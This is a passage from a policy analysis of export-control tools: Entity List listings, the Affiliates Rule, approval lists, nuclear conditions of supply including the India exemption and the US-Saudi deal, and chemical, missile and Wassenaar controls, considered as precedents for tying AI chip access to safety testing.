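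In March 2025 the US added about 80 entities to its export control list, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. The committee judged that the academy had developed large models and advanced chips for military purposes. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes the academy's protest that the decision lacked any factual basis.

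DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose low-cost model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was not in that batch. According to a June 2026 Reuters report in Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, the committee approved DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT for listing later in the year, and more than 100 other companies were waiting for their listings to be published. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and trying to obtain American chips through shell companies. BIS held the names back while the administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

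BIS made no additions between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it listed seven Southeast Asian companies. They included Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. DeepSeek was still not listed. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but described no specific violation by Apex, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. A subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent unless the entry specifies it. The Commerce Department had reportedly cleared Alibaba itself to buy H200s six months earlier.

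The clearest evidence on whether these lists work comes from server makers, and it isn't encouraging. After BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019, former executives founded Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and kept customers such as Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, about six years after Sugon. In 2023, it listed the parent of Inspur, China's largest server maker, but Intel and IBM soon resumed business with the subsidiaries. BIS listed six of those subsidiaries about two years later.

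### Extending a listing to affiliates

Inspur's subsidiaries could keep buying because BIS did not apply a listed company's restrictions to legally separate companies that it owned. The restrictions did cover its branches and operating divisions, which are not legally separate. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half.

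National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how the rule applies to different ownership structures. If one listed party owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the rule covers that company. If a listed party owns half of a company that owns half of a second, the rule covers both, although the listed party's economic share in the second is only a quarter. The rule does not cover a company in which a listed party owns only 49%, even if that party controls the board. If a covered company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company.

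The rule would have covered any subsidiary in which Inspur owned a stake of at least half. It would not necessarily have covered Nettrix, because former executives of a listed company are not themselves listed owners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced the Affiliates Rule for about six weeks, then suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters went back to the older test of legal separateness. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the new end date of the truce. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the rule has not been repealed and advises exporters to prepare their ownership checks now.

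### Whether refusing safety commitments could justify a listing

If a foreign developer declines to test its models for dangerous capabilities and an official proposes adding it to the Entity List, has the official met the standard for listing?

The requirement of specific facts would be easy to meet if the developer had refused in writing to join, but much harder if nobody had ever invited it. The list cannot include American companies, so the government could not use it to treat Meta and a foreign company alike, even if both had refused to sign the same document.

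The difficult part is showing an activity contrary to US interests. Of the five examples, obstructing an end-use check comes closest, because refusing to let officials inspect is itself a ground for listing. But those checks concern exported goods and the parties to a sale, so Fortress would pass them without having its models tested. Declining to make a voluntary promise doesn't create a risk of violating the EAR either.

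BIS could argue that the standard's examples are not exhaustive. It has a precedent in human rights, which have no obvious connection to diversion or weapons. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions may be imposed for human rights violations* describes a rule in which BIS added human rights to the standard, presenting this as its long-held position, and listed 11 entities on that ground. BIS noted that a US appeals court had affirmed its authority to do so in 2022. BIS could likewise declare that building highly capable models without testing them for weapons risks is contrary to national security.

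Listing a developer only for refusing safety commitments would currently be hard to reconcile with the voluntary White House accord and the American campaign against strict AI rules abroad. The case would be stronger if the developer had released a model that gave real help with a pathogen and still refused to test its next one. The specific facts would then concern a danger, and the refusal would show that the danger was likely to continue. The legal standard is probably broad enough for that kind of listing, but refusal alone looks insufficient. BIS's stated reasons for listing AI developers have so far been military.

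### The arguments for and against a list

An exporter can check a customer's name against a list in seconds, without working out what the customer does. This helps most with obscure companies. One of Reuters' sources said that small Chinese firms supplying parts for Russian drones were more urgent to list than famous firms, because American suppliers may not know what the small ones do. A full check takes longer, because BIS expects exporters to treat a slightly different spelling or street name as a match, and to investigate a customer that shares an address with a listed party. Once the Affiliates Rule returns, exporters will also have to find out who owns each customer.

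Supporters also value a list because it makes case-by-case lobbying harder. Once BIS has published a name, an exporter with a large order can't easily argue that its sale is special. But political pressure can still affect whether a name is published. The regulation sets a deadline for the committee's vote but not for publication, which allowed one political decision to hold up more than 100 names that the committee had already approved. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Holding back a listing has a wider effect than giving in to pressure over one license, because it leaves every supplier free to sell to that company.

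The most common objection is that companies change their names. In the Reuters report, Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared the work to whack-a-mole. BIS can respond by listing an address or by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a particular exporter that it now needs a licence to supply a suspected front company. A new company also needs time to find suppliers, premises and bank accounts, but this delay matters little if BIS takes six years to notice the company.

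Listed companies complain that they get no warning and little chance to defend themselves. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. The Act also removes most ordinary grounds for judicial review. The argument against advance notice is strong, since a company that saw a listing coming would stockpile, but it doesn't explain why the notice should stay vague after the listing. A company can't rebut facts it hasn't seen, and review by four departments is a poor substitute for a chance to respond if all four are reading the same undisclosed file. Alibaba has had more success against a separate Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Global Times reports that a US federal judge ruled in Alibaba's favour in October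 2026 and blocked some of the restrictions.

The most important objection for safety commitments is that listing may give developers little incentive to change. A developer will change its behaviour to get off a list only if it expects the change to work, and a single department's doubts can block a removal request. BIS removed several Chinese entries when it suspended the Affiliates Rule, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule*, but removals that coincide with a trade truce don't show companies that reform would get them removed. A defender could answer that the threat of listing influences companies earlier, while they still have access to lose. This is plausible only if those companies know what conduct would get them listed, and neither the standard nor any published listing includes a requirement that developers test their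 models.

### Lists of approved buyers

A government can also publish the names of buyers it trusts, as BIS does in its validated end-user programme. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the departments that vote on the Entity List must agree unanimously to admit a company to the programme, but a majority can remove it. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority and removing it takes a unanimous vote, so under both systems the restrictive outcome needs fewer votes.

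Validated end users receive approved goods without individual licences, while other buyers can still apply for licences. An approval list is much stricter when buyers who are not on it cannot buy at all. BIS's November 2026 rule moves partly toward this with its approved chip designers and preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes.

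A refusal list differs from an approval list mainly in that it lets companies buy before anyone has examined them. In the invented population from the discussion of diversion, 50 of the 1,000 buyers would divert their chips. Suppose officials have time to examine 100 buyers, chosen at random, and judge each one correctly. On average, they will find five diverters and 95 honest buyers. Under a refusal list, the other 45 diverters can go on buying. If an approval list is the only route, none of the 45 can buy, but neither can 855 honest companies. Better targeting would improve the refusal list a great deal, since officials with good intelligence might find most of the diverters among the first 100 buyers they examine. It would do little for the approval list, because officials who examine 100 buyers can approve at most 100.

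An approval list makes renaming pointless, since a shell company with a new name must still be approved before it can buy. A genuine newcomer must be approved too, but it has no record of lawful purchases to show and may have no data centre to inspect, while its established competitors go on buying.

If the government made safety testing a condition of entry to the list, a newcomer would have nothing to test, because it needs chips to train its first model. The committee would have to admit it on a promise to test later or keep it out. Officials would no longer need to prove anything against a developer that had refused to make safety commitments, because it would stay off the list by default. But a developer that had never had the chance to make them would also stay off, unless the government gave it a way to apply.

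## Nuclear trade: safeguards as a condition of supply, and the exceptions

Refusal and approval lists sort buyers one at a time, whereas nuclear suppliers look first at the buyer's state. Since 1992 they have agreed not to sell reactors, fuel or related equipment to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers until it opens all of its peaceful nuclear work to international inspectors. A requirement like this, which the buyer or its state must accept before suppliers may export at all, is called a condition of supply. It is the closest precedent for making access to AI chips depend on safety commitments. Suppliers have had to decide more than once what to do about a customer that would not accept it.

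### From the treaty to the 1992 rule

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state has not diverted civilian nuclear material to military use. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty.

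Article III.2 of the treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, turned this rule into three conditions for buyers outside the treaty (United Nations, 2000). The buyer must not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on the material and the supplied equipment, and must not re-export either to a state that lacks such safeguards.

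All three conditions are tied to the goods supplied. An outsider could import a reactor, accept inspections there, and make plutonium for weapons at a second reactor it had built itself, perhaps with engineers who had trained at the first. A chip rule that required a developer to test only the models it trained on American chips would have the same gap.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (RIA Novosti, 2008) dates its founding to 1975. The group wrote common guidelines, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254, and a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export triggers safeguards. At first the guidelines, like Article III.2, covered only the items a supplier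 had sold.

The suppliers closed the gap slowly. A 1978 US law already required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted the same policy and Italy was about to, according to *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), an archive's summary of a British diplomatic file. Germany, with Australian support, proposed adding the policy to the group's guidelines. *Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023) records that the Germans wanted to begin with a separate statement because a formal amendment might put off new suppliers. The group, then 27 countries, adopted that statement in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 and later added the rule to the guidelines. In the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), the members also appealed to every other exporting state to adopt the policy,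 since a buyer they refused could otherwise buy from another country.

Under paragraph 4(a) of INFCIRC/254, in the edition circulated as the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers should transfer trigger-list items only to a state with an IAEA agreement in force. That agreement must require safeguards on "all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities". (Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.) Without the words "and future", a state could accept inspection of its existing plants and build new ones that were exempt.

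Full-scope safeguards make a state eligible to buy but do not entitle it to a sale. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier must also be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation, and it may add other conditions. The guidelines cover physical protection in a separate paragraph. Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with excellent guards and untested models, would satisfy the equivalent of that paragraph, but this would not count towards the safeguards requirement.

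The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own licensing law, and any change needs unanimous consent. Belfield's proposal to reserve advanced chips for states with certified AI regulation follows this model closely.

### Old plants and old contracts

The suppliers wrote two exceptions into the rule from the start. Under paragraph 4(b), a supplier may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if it considers the goods "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. A reactor short of spare parts endangers the people near it, whatever their government's view of the treaty. The members support suspending other transfers to a state that violates its safeguards obligations, but that provision does not cover transfers made under the safety exception.

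Russia stretched the exception to cover ordinary fuel. Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai, has two American-built reactors. The United States stopped fuelling them after its 1978 law, and France and then China supplied them instead. Russia shipped fuel in 2001, citing safety, although most other members had told it in December 2000 that the sale did not qualify. Their objection is understandable, because an operator who runs out of fuel can shut the reactor down safely. If "safe operation" includes fuel, the exception covers most of what an existing plant buys. Russia declined a further Indian request in 2004 but used the exception again in 2006, when Washington was preparing to seek a general exemption for India.

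The other original exception, in paragraph 4(c), covers "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992", with a later cut-off for states that adhered later. The supplied items themselves must still be under safeguards. Russia relied on this exception for two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, which the Soviet Union had agreed to build in 1988.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. By then it had built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and contracted for another. When plans for two more became public around 2010, China argued that a 2003 cooperation agreement covered them. US officials replied that China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined and would need an exemption from the group. China built them anyway, then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma started at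 the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects the Chinese-supplied reactors but not Pakistan's military plants.

The dispute is partly about what "agreements" means. For the original members, the exception covers earlier "agreements or contracts", while for later members the text mentions only "agreements". If the word means a contract for a particular reactor, the exception expires when that reactor is finished. If it includes a general promise of cooperation between two governments, the exception can cover reactors that nobody had planned when the promise was made. China has not published the 2003 agreement, so outsiders can't check its terms.

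At both Tarapur and Chashma, the government that wanted the sale also decided whether the exception applied, and the other members could only protest. A chip rule that exempted existing cloud contracts would encourage the same behaviour unless it set a firm cut-off date and someone other than the seller decided which contracts qualified.

### The exemption for India

India wanted new reactors and a steady supply of uranium, which neither exception could provide. It had refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and so refused full-scope safeguards. It also declined to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests or to stop producing material for weapons. But the NPT would have admitted India only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which meant dismantling its arsenal, so India had never had a chance to join on terms comparable to China's.

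In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civil nuclear cooperation. India offered several things in place of what it had refused:

- It would separate its civil plants from its military ones. In March 2006 it promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied reactors that would have had safeguards anyway, so the gain was eight. Another eight stayed outside.
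- It would conclude a safeguards agreement for the civil plants and sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access to sites and information.
- It would keep to the voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests that it had declared after its tests in 1998.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it, and it would match its export controls to the group's lists. (Enrichment and reprocessing make reactor fuel, and they can also make the core of a bomb.)

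India had to change little to keep the last two promises, because it was already observing the moratorium and had no record of selling such technology. The separation plan and the protocol did require changes. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists the separation, safeguards and export-control steps among the commitments on which the group based its decision.

The exemption needed consensus, so a single member could have stopped it. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without approval, RIA Novosti reported. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" and looked forward to a revised draft, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). The six sceptical members were New Zealand, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. They wanted an end to supply if India tested a weapon, an explicit bar on enrichment and reprocessing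 technology, and a regular review.

The group met again on 4 September. During the meeting, India's foreign minister reaffirmed the country's position on disarmament and non-proliferation in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008). The members adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The peace organisation WILPF attributes the result to strong-arm American pressure on the six. The Indian minister's statement probably helped too, because it gave them something to cite at home.

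The sceptics got less than they had asked for, because the waiver does not refer directly to future tests and draws on the minister's statement instead, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). Members may sell India trigger-list items for safeguarded civil plants, but they must tell each other about these sales, and any member can call for consultations if circumstances change. Under the guidelines, consultations after a nuclear explosion can lead members to end supply. They would have to agree on a joint cutoff, though each could stop its own exports at any time.

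India kept its main promises, bringing its Additional Protocol into force in 2014 and placing the 14 reactors under safeguards by the end of that year. Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider the protocol weak compared with the standard model. Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada sold India uranium.

American companies gained much less than the Bush administration had predicted. None has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. A large part of the reason was a 2010 Indian law that let plant operators claim against their suppliers after an accident. India replaced that law in December 2025.

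The exemption let India buy from the group's members but gave it no say in the group's rules. India applied for membership in 2016, but members meeting in Seoul that June agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News, lists China, Switzerland and Austria among those resisting. The application was still pending in February 2026 (EurAsian Times, 2026). If India joined, the consensus rule would let it block Pakistan's admission, so members have reason to settle both cases before admitting either country.

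### Tighter terms for enrichment, and US permits for know-how

A reactor and an enrichment plant carry very different risks, and since 2011 the suppliers have set a separate standard for enrichment and reprocessing. A supplier should not authorise such a transfer unless the recipient meets at least six criteria:

1. It belongs to the NPT and complies fully with it.
2. It is not facing an unresolved IAEA finding of a serious safeguards breach.
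3. It adheres to the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it applies effective export controls.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
5. It has promised the supplier to meet agreed standards of physical protection.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to international safety conventions.

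India fails the first criterion, so the exemption opened the market for reactors and fuel to it and left the most sensitive technology closed.

The fifth criterion is a security condition and the sixth is a safety commitment, so nuclear suppliers already make export conditional on both. But the sixth criterion covers only a small class of goods, and it refers to standards that the IAEA had written long before. AI suppliers have no comparable set of agreed standards to cite.

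The recipient also needs an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, other suitable safeguards arrangements with the IAEA. The members added this alternative with Argentina and Brazil in mind, because the two countries' joint agency already inspected their plants. Even an eligible buyer should receive established enrichment equipment only as a "black box" that it can operate but not copy, and it should commit not to enrich uranium above 20%.

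The US Department of Energy grades access to nuclear know-how in a similar way. Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers technology and assistance, such as reactor designs and training, while other rules cover the hardware. Under the version that took effect in 2015, a company may share most civil reactor technology with listed destinations under a general authorisation, so it reports what it has done but does not apply first. Most of those destinations have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. For any other country, the company needs a specific authorisation, which the Secretary of Energy can grant only if the State Department agrees. The company also needs a specific authorisation to share enrichment or reprocessing technology with any destination.

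Part 810 has its own exception for safety. Under a general authorisation, a company can help an existing safeguarded plant with operational safety, even in an unlisted country, if it notifies the department and the department approves.

The Secretary decides on a specific authorisation by weighing published factors, including whether the country belongs to the NPT, whether it has accepted full-scope safeguards, how much the technology would add to what it already has, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere. A missing commitment therefore counts against an application but does not decide it. The chip rules have no comparable factor for missing safety tests. India is not on the general list, but in March 2025 the department gave the American company Holtec a specific authorisation to share its small-reactor design with three named Indian firms.

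### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and negotiated a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, so suppliers can sell it reactors under the 1992 rule. It also wants to enrich uranium, and it refuses the Additional Protocol. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it in July 2026 that does not require the protocol and could allow enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments will first carry out a two-year joint study. If they then agree to proceed with enrichment, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5%, and to 20% after another study.

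Washington substituted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which IAEA inspectors would apply. The Arms Control Association's comparison suggests that it is considerably narrower than the protocol:

| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites open to inspectors | Sites across the nuclear programme, including mines and centrifuge workshops with no nuclear material | Sites of US–Saudi nuclear cooperation |
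| Short-notice visits | Yes | Yes, on 24 hours' notice, or two if inspectors are already there |
| Suspected undeclared sites | Inspectors can request access | No clear right of access; the two governments consult the IAEA |

It is debatable whether a later transfer of enrichment technology would fit the group's guidelines. The administration could say that the bilateral agreement is one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" that suppliers may accept while a recipient works towards a protocol, since the IAEA's board must approve it before any cooperation begins. That reading is strained, because the alternative is for states working towards a protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to do so. Murphy (2026) reports that the IAEA chief said something close to the protocol on some points was being prepared, which may narrow the gap. Saudi Arabia also has a problem with the third criterion.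 The administration's own assessment, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, concedes that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia has at least two years to introduce them.

The case for the agreement rests on competition from other suppliers. *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, in The Straits Times, reports that Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards. But according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, there is no public evidence that either country offered enrichment. A rival's willingness to sell reactors is a reason to compete on reactors, but it doesn't justify relaxing the terms for enrichment, which no rival is known to have offered.

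President Trump then added a different kind of condition, announcing that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). The signed text does not include this condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would come into force later in December 2026, although the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, could make it hard to carry out.

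The neighbouring United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the US. That agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if Washington gives a neighbour better ones, and it may now have grounds to do so. For 17 years it has had worse terms than those its neighbour is about to receive without making the same commitment.

### Partial compliance or a reward for refusal

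Defenders of the Indian exemption can argue that it achieved more than refusing to supply India had. The embargo had lasted 34 years by 2008, by RIA Novosti's count, and in that time India had not joined the NPT and had tested again in 1998. The exemption brought eight more reactors under inspection and an Additional Protocol into force, and India has kept its testing moratorium. If India was never going to accept full-scope safeguards, the suppliers got part of the commitment instead of none.

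Critics called the exception for India a surrender. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) predicted "harm for decades to come". India had chosen which plants to open to inspection, and it decides whether each new reactor of its own design is civil or military. Critics also worried that importing uranium would free India's own supply for weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state mines 400 tonnes a year and its civil reactors use 300. If it imports those 300 tonnes, it can use 300 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, even if inspectors account for every imported kilogram. This worry was realistic because India was short of uranium before 2008.

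The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in early 2009 and about 180 in early 2025. Its estimates for Pakistan, which had no exemption, rose from about 60 to about 170. Because the two arsenals grew by similar amounts, imported uranium may have had little to do with India's growth. But Pakistan may also have been building in response to what it expected India to do, so the comparison is inconclusive. Inspection of civil reactors didn't restrain either military programme.

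The order of events weakened the suppliers' position. They opened the market in September 2008, but it was about six years before the protocol took effect and the last of the promised reactors came under inspection. India kept its word, but if it had stalled, the suppliers would have had to agree to reimpose a ban that would hit their own exporters' new contracts. They could have opened the market in stages, for example by allowing fuel for each reactor as it came under inspection and sales of new reactors only once the protocol was in force.

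On this evidence, the exemption drew India into partial compliance, but the suppliers gave up a lot for a modest result. Its effect on other outsiders was worse, because the suppliers exempted a country by name and set no standard that others could meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Making the same promises as India would not have made it eligible for anything, so it had no reason to make them, and China was willing to sell it reactors anyway. A government that exempted one important AI developer from safety commitments would put smaller developers in Pakistan's position. If the government instead published terms for partial access that any developer could meet, a developer that could not accept the full commitments would still have something to gain by testing its models.

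## Chemical, missile and other dual-use controls on outsiders

Nuclear suppliers demand much the same of an outsider whether it wants a reactor or reactor fuel. Governments that control chemicals, missiles and other dual-use goods vary their demands far more by item, so an outsider can be allowed to buy one product and barred from buying a related one.

Four arrangements cover most of this trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty with its own inspectors. The other three are informal groups of governments that agree on common lists and apply them through their own licensing laws: the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and most other dual-use goods.

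### Three schedules of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997. By 2020 it had 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside. It sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much industry needs them.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which armies have used or stockpiled and which have little or no peaceful use. The WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains that a party may transfer them only to another party, and only for medical, pharmaceutical, protective or research purposes. The recipient may not transfer them to a third state.

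Schedule 2 chemicals are also dangerous, but they have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in inks and can be made into mustard gas in one step. For the first three years, parties could sell these chemicals to outsiders who provided an end-use certificate. Since 29 April 2000, parties have been allowed to trade them with outsiders only in weak mixtures or consumer goods.

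Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene for making plastics. A party may still sell these to an outsider if it first obtains a certificate from the buyer's government. The treaty text in Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* requires the government to state the type and quantity of the chemical, its end use, and the end user's name and address, and to promise that nobody will re-transfer the chemical or use it for a prohibited purpose.

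Under the US rules in the eCFR, an exporter may need a licence as well as the certificate. British officials ask for the certificate as part of the licence application and normally reject an undertaking more than six months old, according to the Export Control Organisation's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals*.

Companies in states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell thiodiglycol to an ink maker in Egypt, however careful the ink maker is, because Egypt has not joined. Only the Egyptian government can change that. To buy triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in detergents, the ink maker needs a letter from the Egyptian government and a supplier with any licence the supplier's own country requires.

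The treaty required its members to consider further measures on Schedule 3 chemicals by April 2002. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the Convention, noted in a decision that such measures could help prevent proliferation and encourage more states to join (OPCW). The members kept the certificates and did not extend the ban. Extending it would have disrupted a much larger legitimate trade.

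The trade rules gave governments a reason to join that became stronger as membership grew, since every new party was one more supplier that outsiders could no longer use. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing sales to members. But trade was only one of several motives, and it has had little effect on the holdouts. Egypt, for instance, has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons.

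Membership is also weaker evidence of good practice than the ban implies. OPCW (2021) found that 119 parties, or 62%, had legislation that fully covered the Convention's basic measures. Only 65% had laws that fully provided for reporting Schedule 1 transfers. The ban applies to the Egyptian ink maker but not to a buyer in a member state that has no such law.

### Missiles and drones

The United States and six other countries set up the missile regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its most sensitive class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems. (Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.)

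Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I items, whatever the buyer wants them for. They may approve a sale on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding undertakings on use and resale, and if the exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that the item is put only to its stated use. Until further notice, members are not to authorise any transfer of Category I production facilities. The stricter rule makes sense because a state that buys a missile factory can keep making missiles and sell them to others.

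Category II consists of less sensitive drones and components, which governments review case by case. But the strong presumption of denial also applies to any listed item that officials conclude is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

These rules apply to exports to all countries, including members. Outsiders can also adopt the Guidelines without joining. China agreed to do so in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and Israel adheres to them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Adhering may improve a country's reputation with licensing officers, but it does not entitle the country to buy anything.

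The drone rules have come under the most pressure. The 1987 limits put large surveillance drones in the same category as ballistic missiles, and from 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax them. In 2020, without waiting for their agreement, it began to treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removed the strong presumption of denial.

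President Biden went further in January 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) promises more flexible case-by-case review of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems". It keeps a general policy against helping countries outside the regime acquire Category I military missiles. It also rules out complete production facilities, which it describes as having "all capabilities necessary to produce a Category I system independently". That wording is narrower than the ban in the Guidelines and may leave room to supply part of a production line.

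In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would unlock the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. Reuters also reported that Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that the enemy would capture the technology. Ukraine, unlike Saudi Arabia, belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, so in this case the risk of capture, a sensible security concern, counted for more than membership.

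Supporters of the changes argue that refusing to sell only shifts sales to China and Turkey. They can also cite RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down the danger of drones being turned into cruise missiles. The reforms have also helped allies. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* links them to US approvals of drones for India and Tomahawk missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands.

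The main worry on the other side is precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them later for conventionally armed missiles. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, he identifies four main parts of US policy that had not changed since 1993 until the January 2025 memorandum loosened them, including the limits on exporting the missiles themselves. His warning looks fairly accurate so far, since the 2020 change covered only slow drones and the 2025 memorandum covers military missiles.

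A country can also improve its standing without joining. In 2026 BIS removed the United Arab Emirates, a non-member, from its country groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that exporters can now support Emirati drone programmes, although they still need any licence the item itself requires.

### Denial notices and undercutting

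The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western suppliers. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. In both groups, each government decides case by case whether to allow sales to outsiders, and there is no general ban. The groups concentrate on the problem that a buyer refused in one country can try another.

Suppose French officials refuse to license the export of a fermentation tank because they suspect the buyer wants it for biological weapons. France sends the other members of the Australia Group a denial notice. The buyer then places the same order in Germany. Under the group's "no undercut" rule, Germany must consult France before approving an essentially identical sale, though it can still approve the sale afterwards.

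Wassenaar members have accepted a weaker obligation. If France had refused to allow the sale of a sensitive item on the Wassenaar list, Germany could approve the same sale without asking. It would have to tell the other members within 60 days, but only if the French refusal was less than three years old. The missile regime's members also exchange denial notices and have a policy against undercutting each other.

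The difference matters most to a buyer whom only one government distrusts. If one Australia Group member refuses the buyer, the others are likely to refuse too. Under Wassenaar, a determined buyer can keep looking for a more lenient government. This weakens the first government's policy but helps a buyer whom that government has misjudged.

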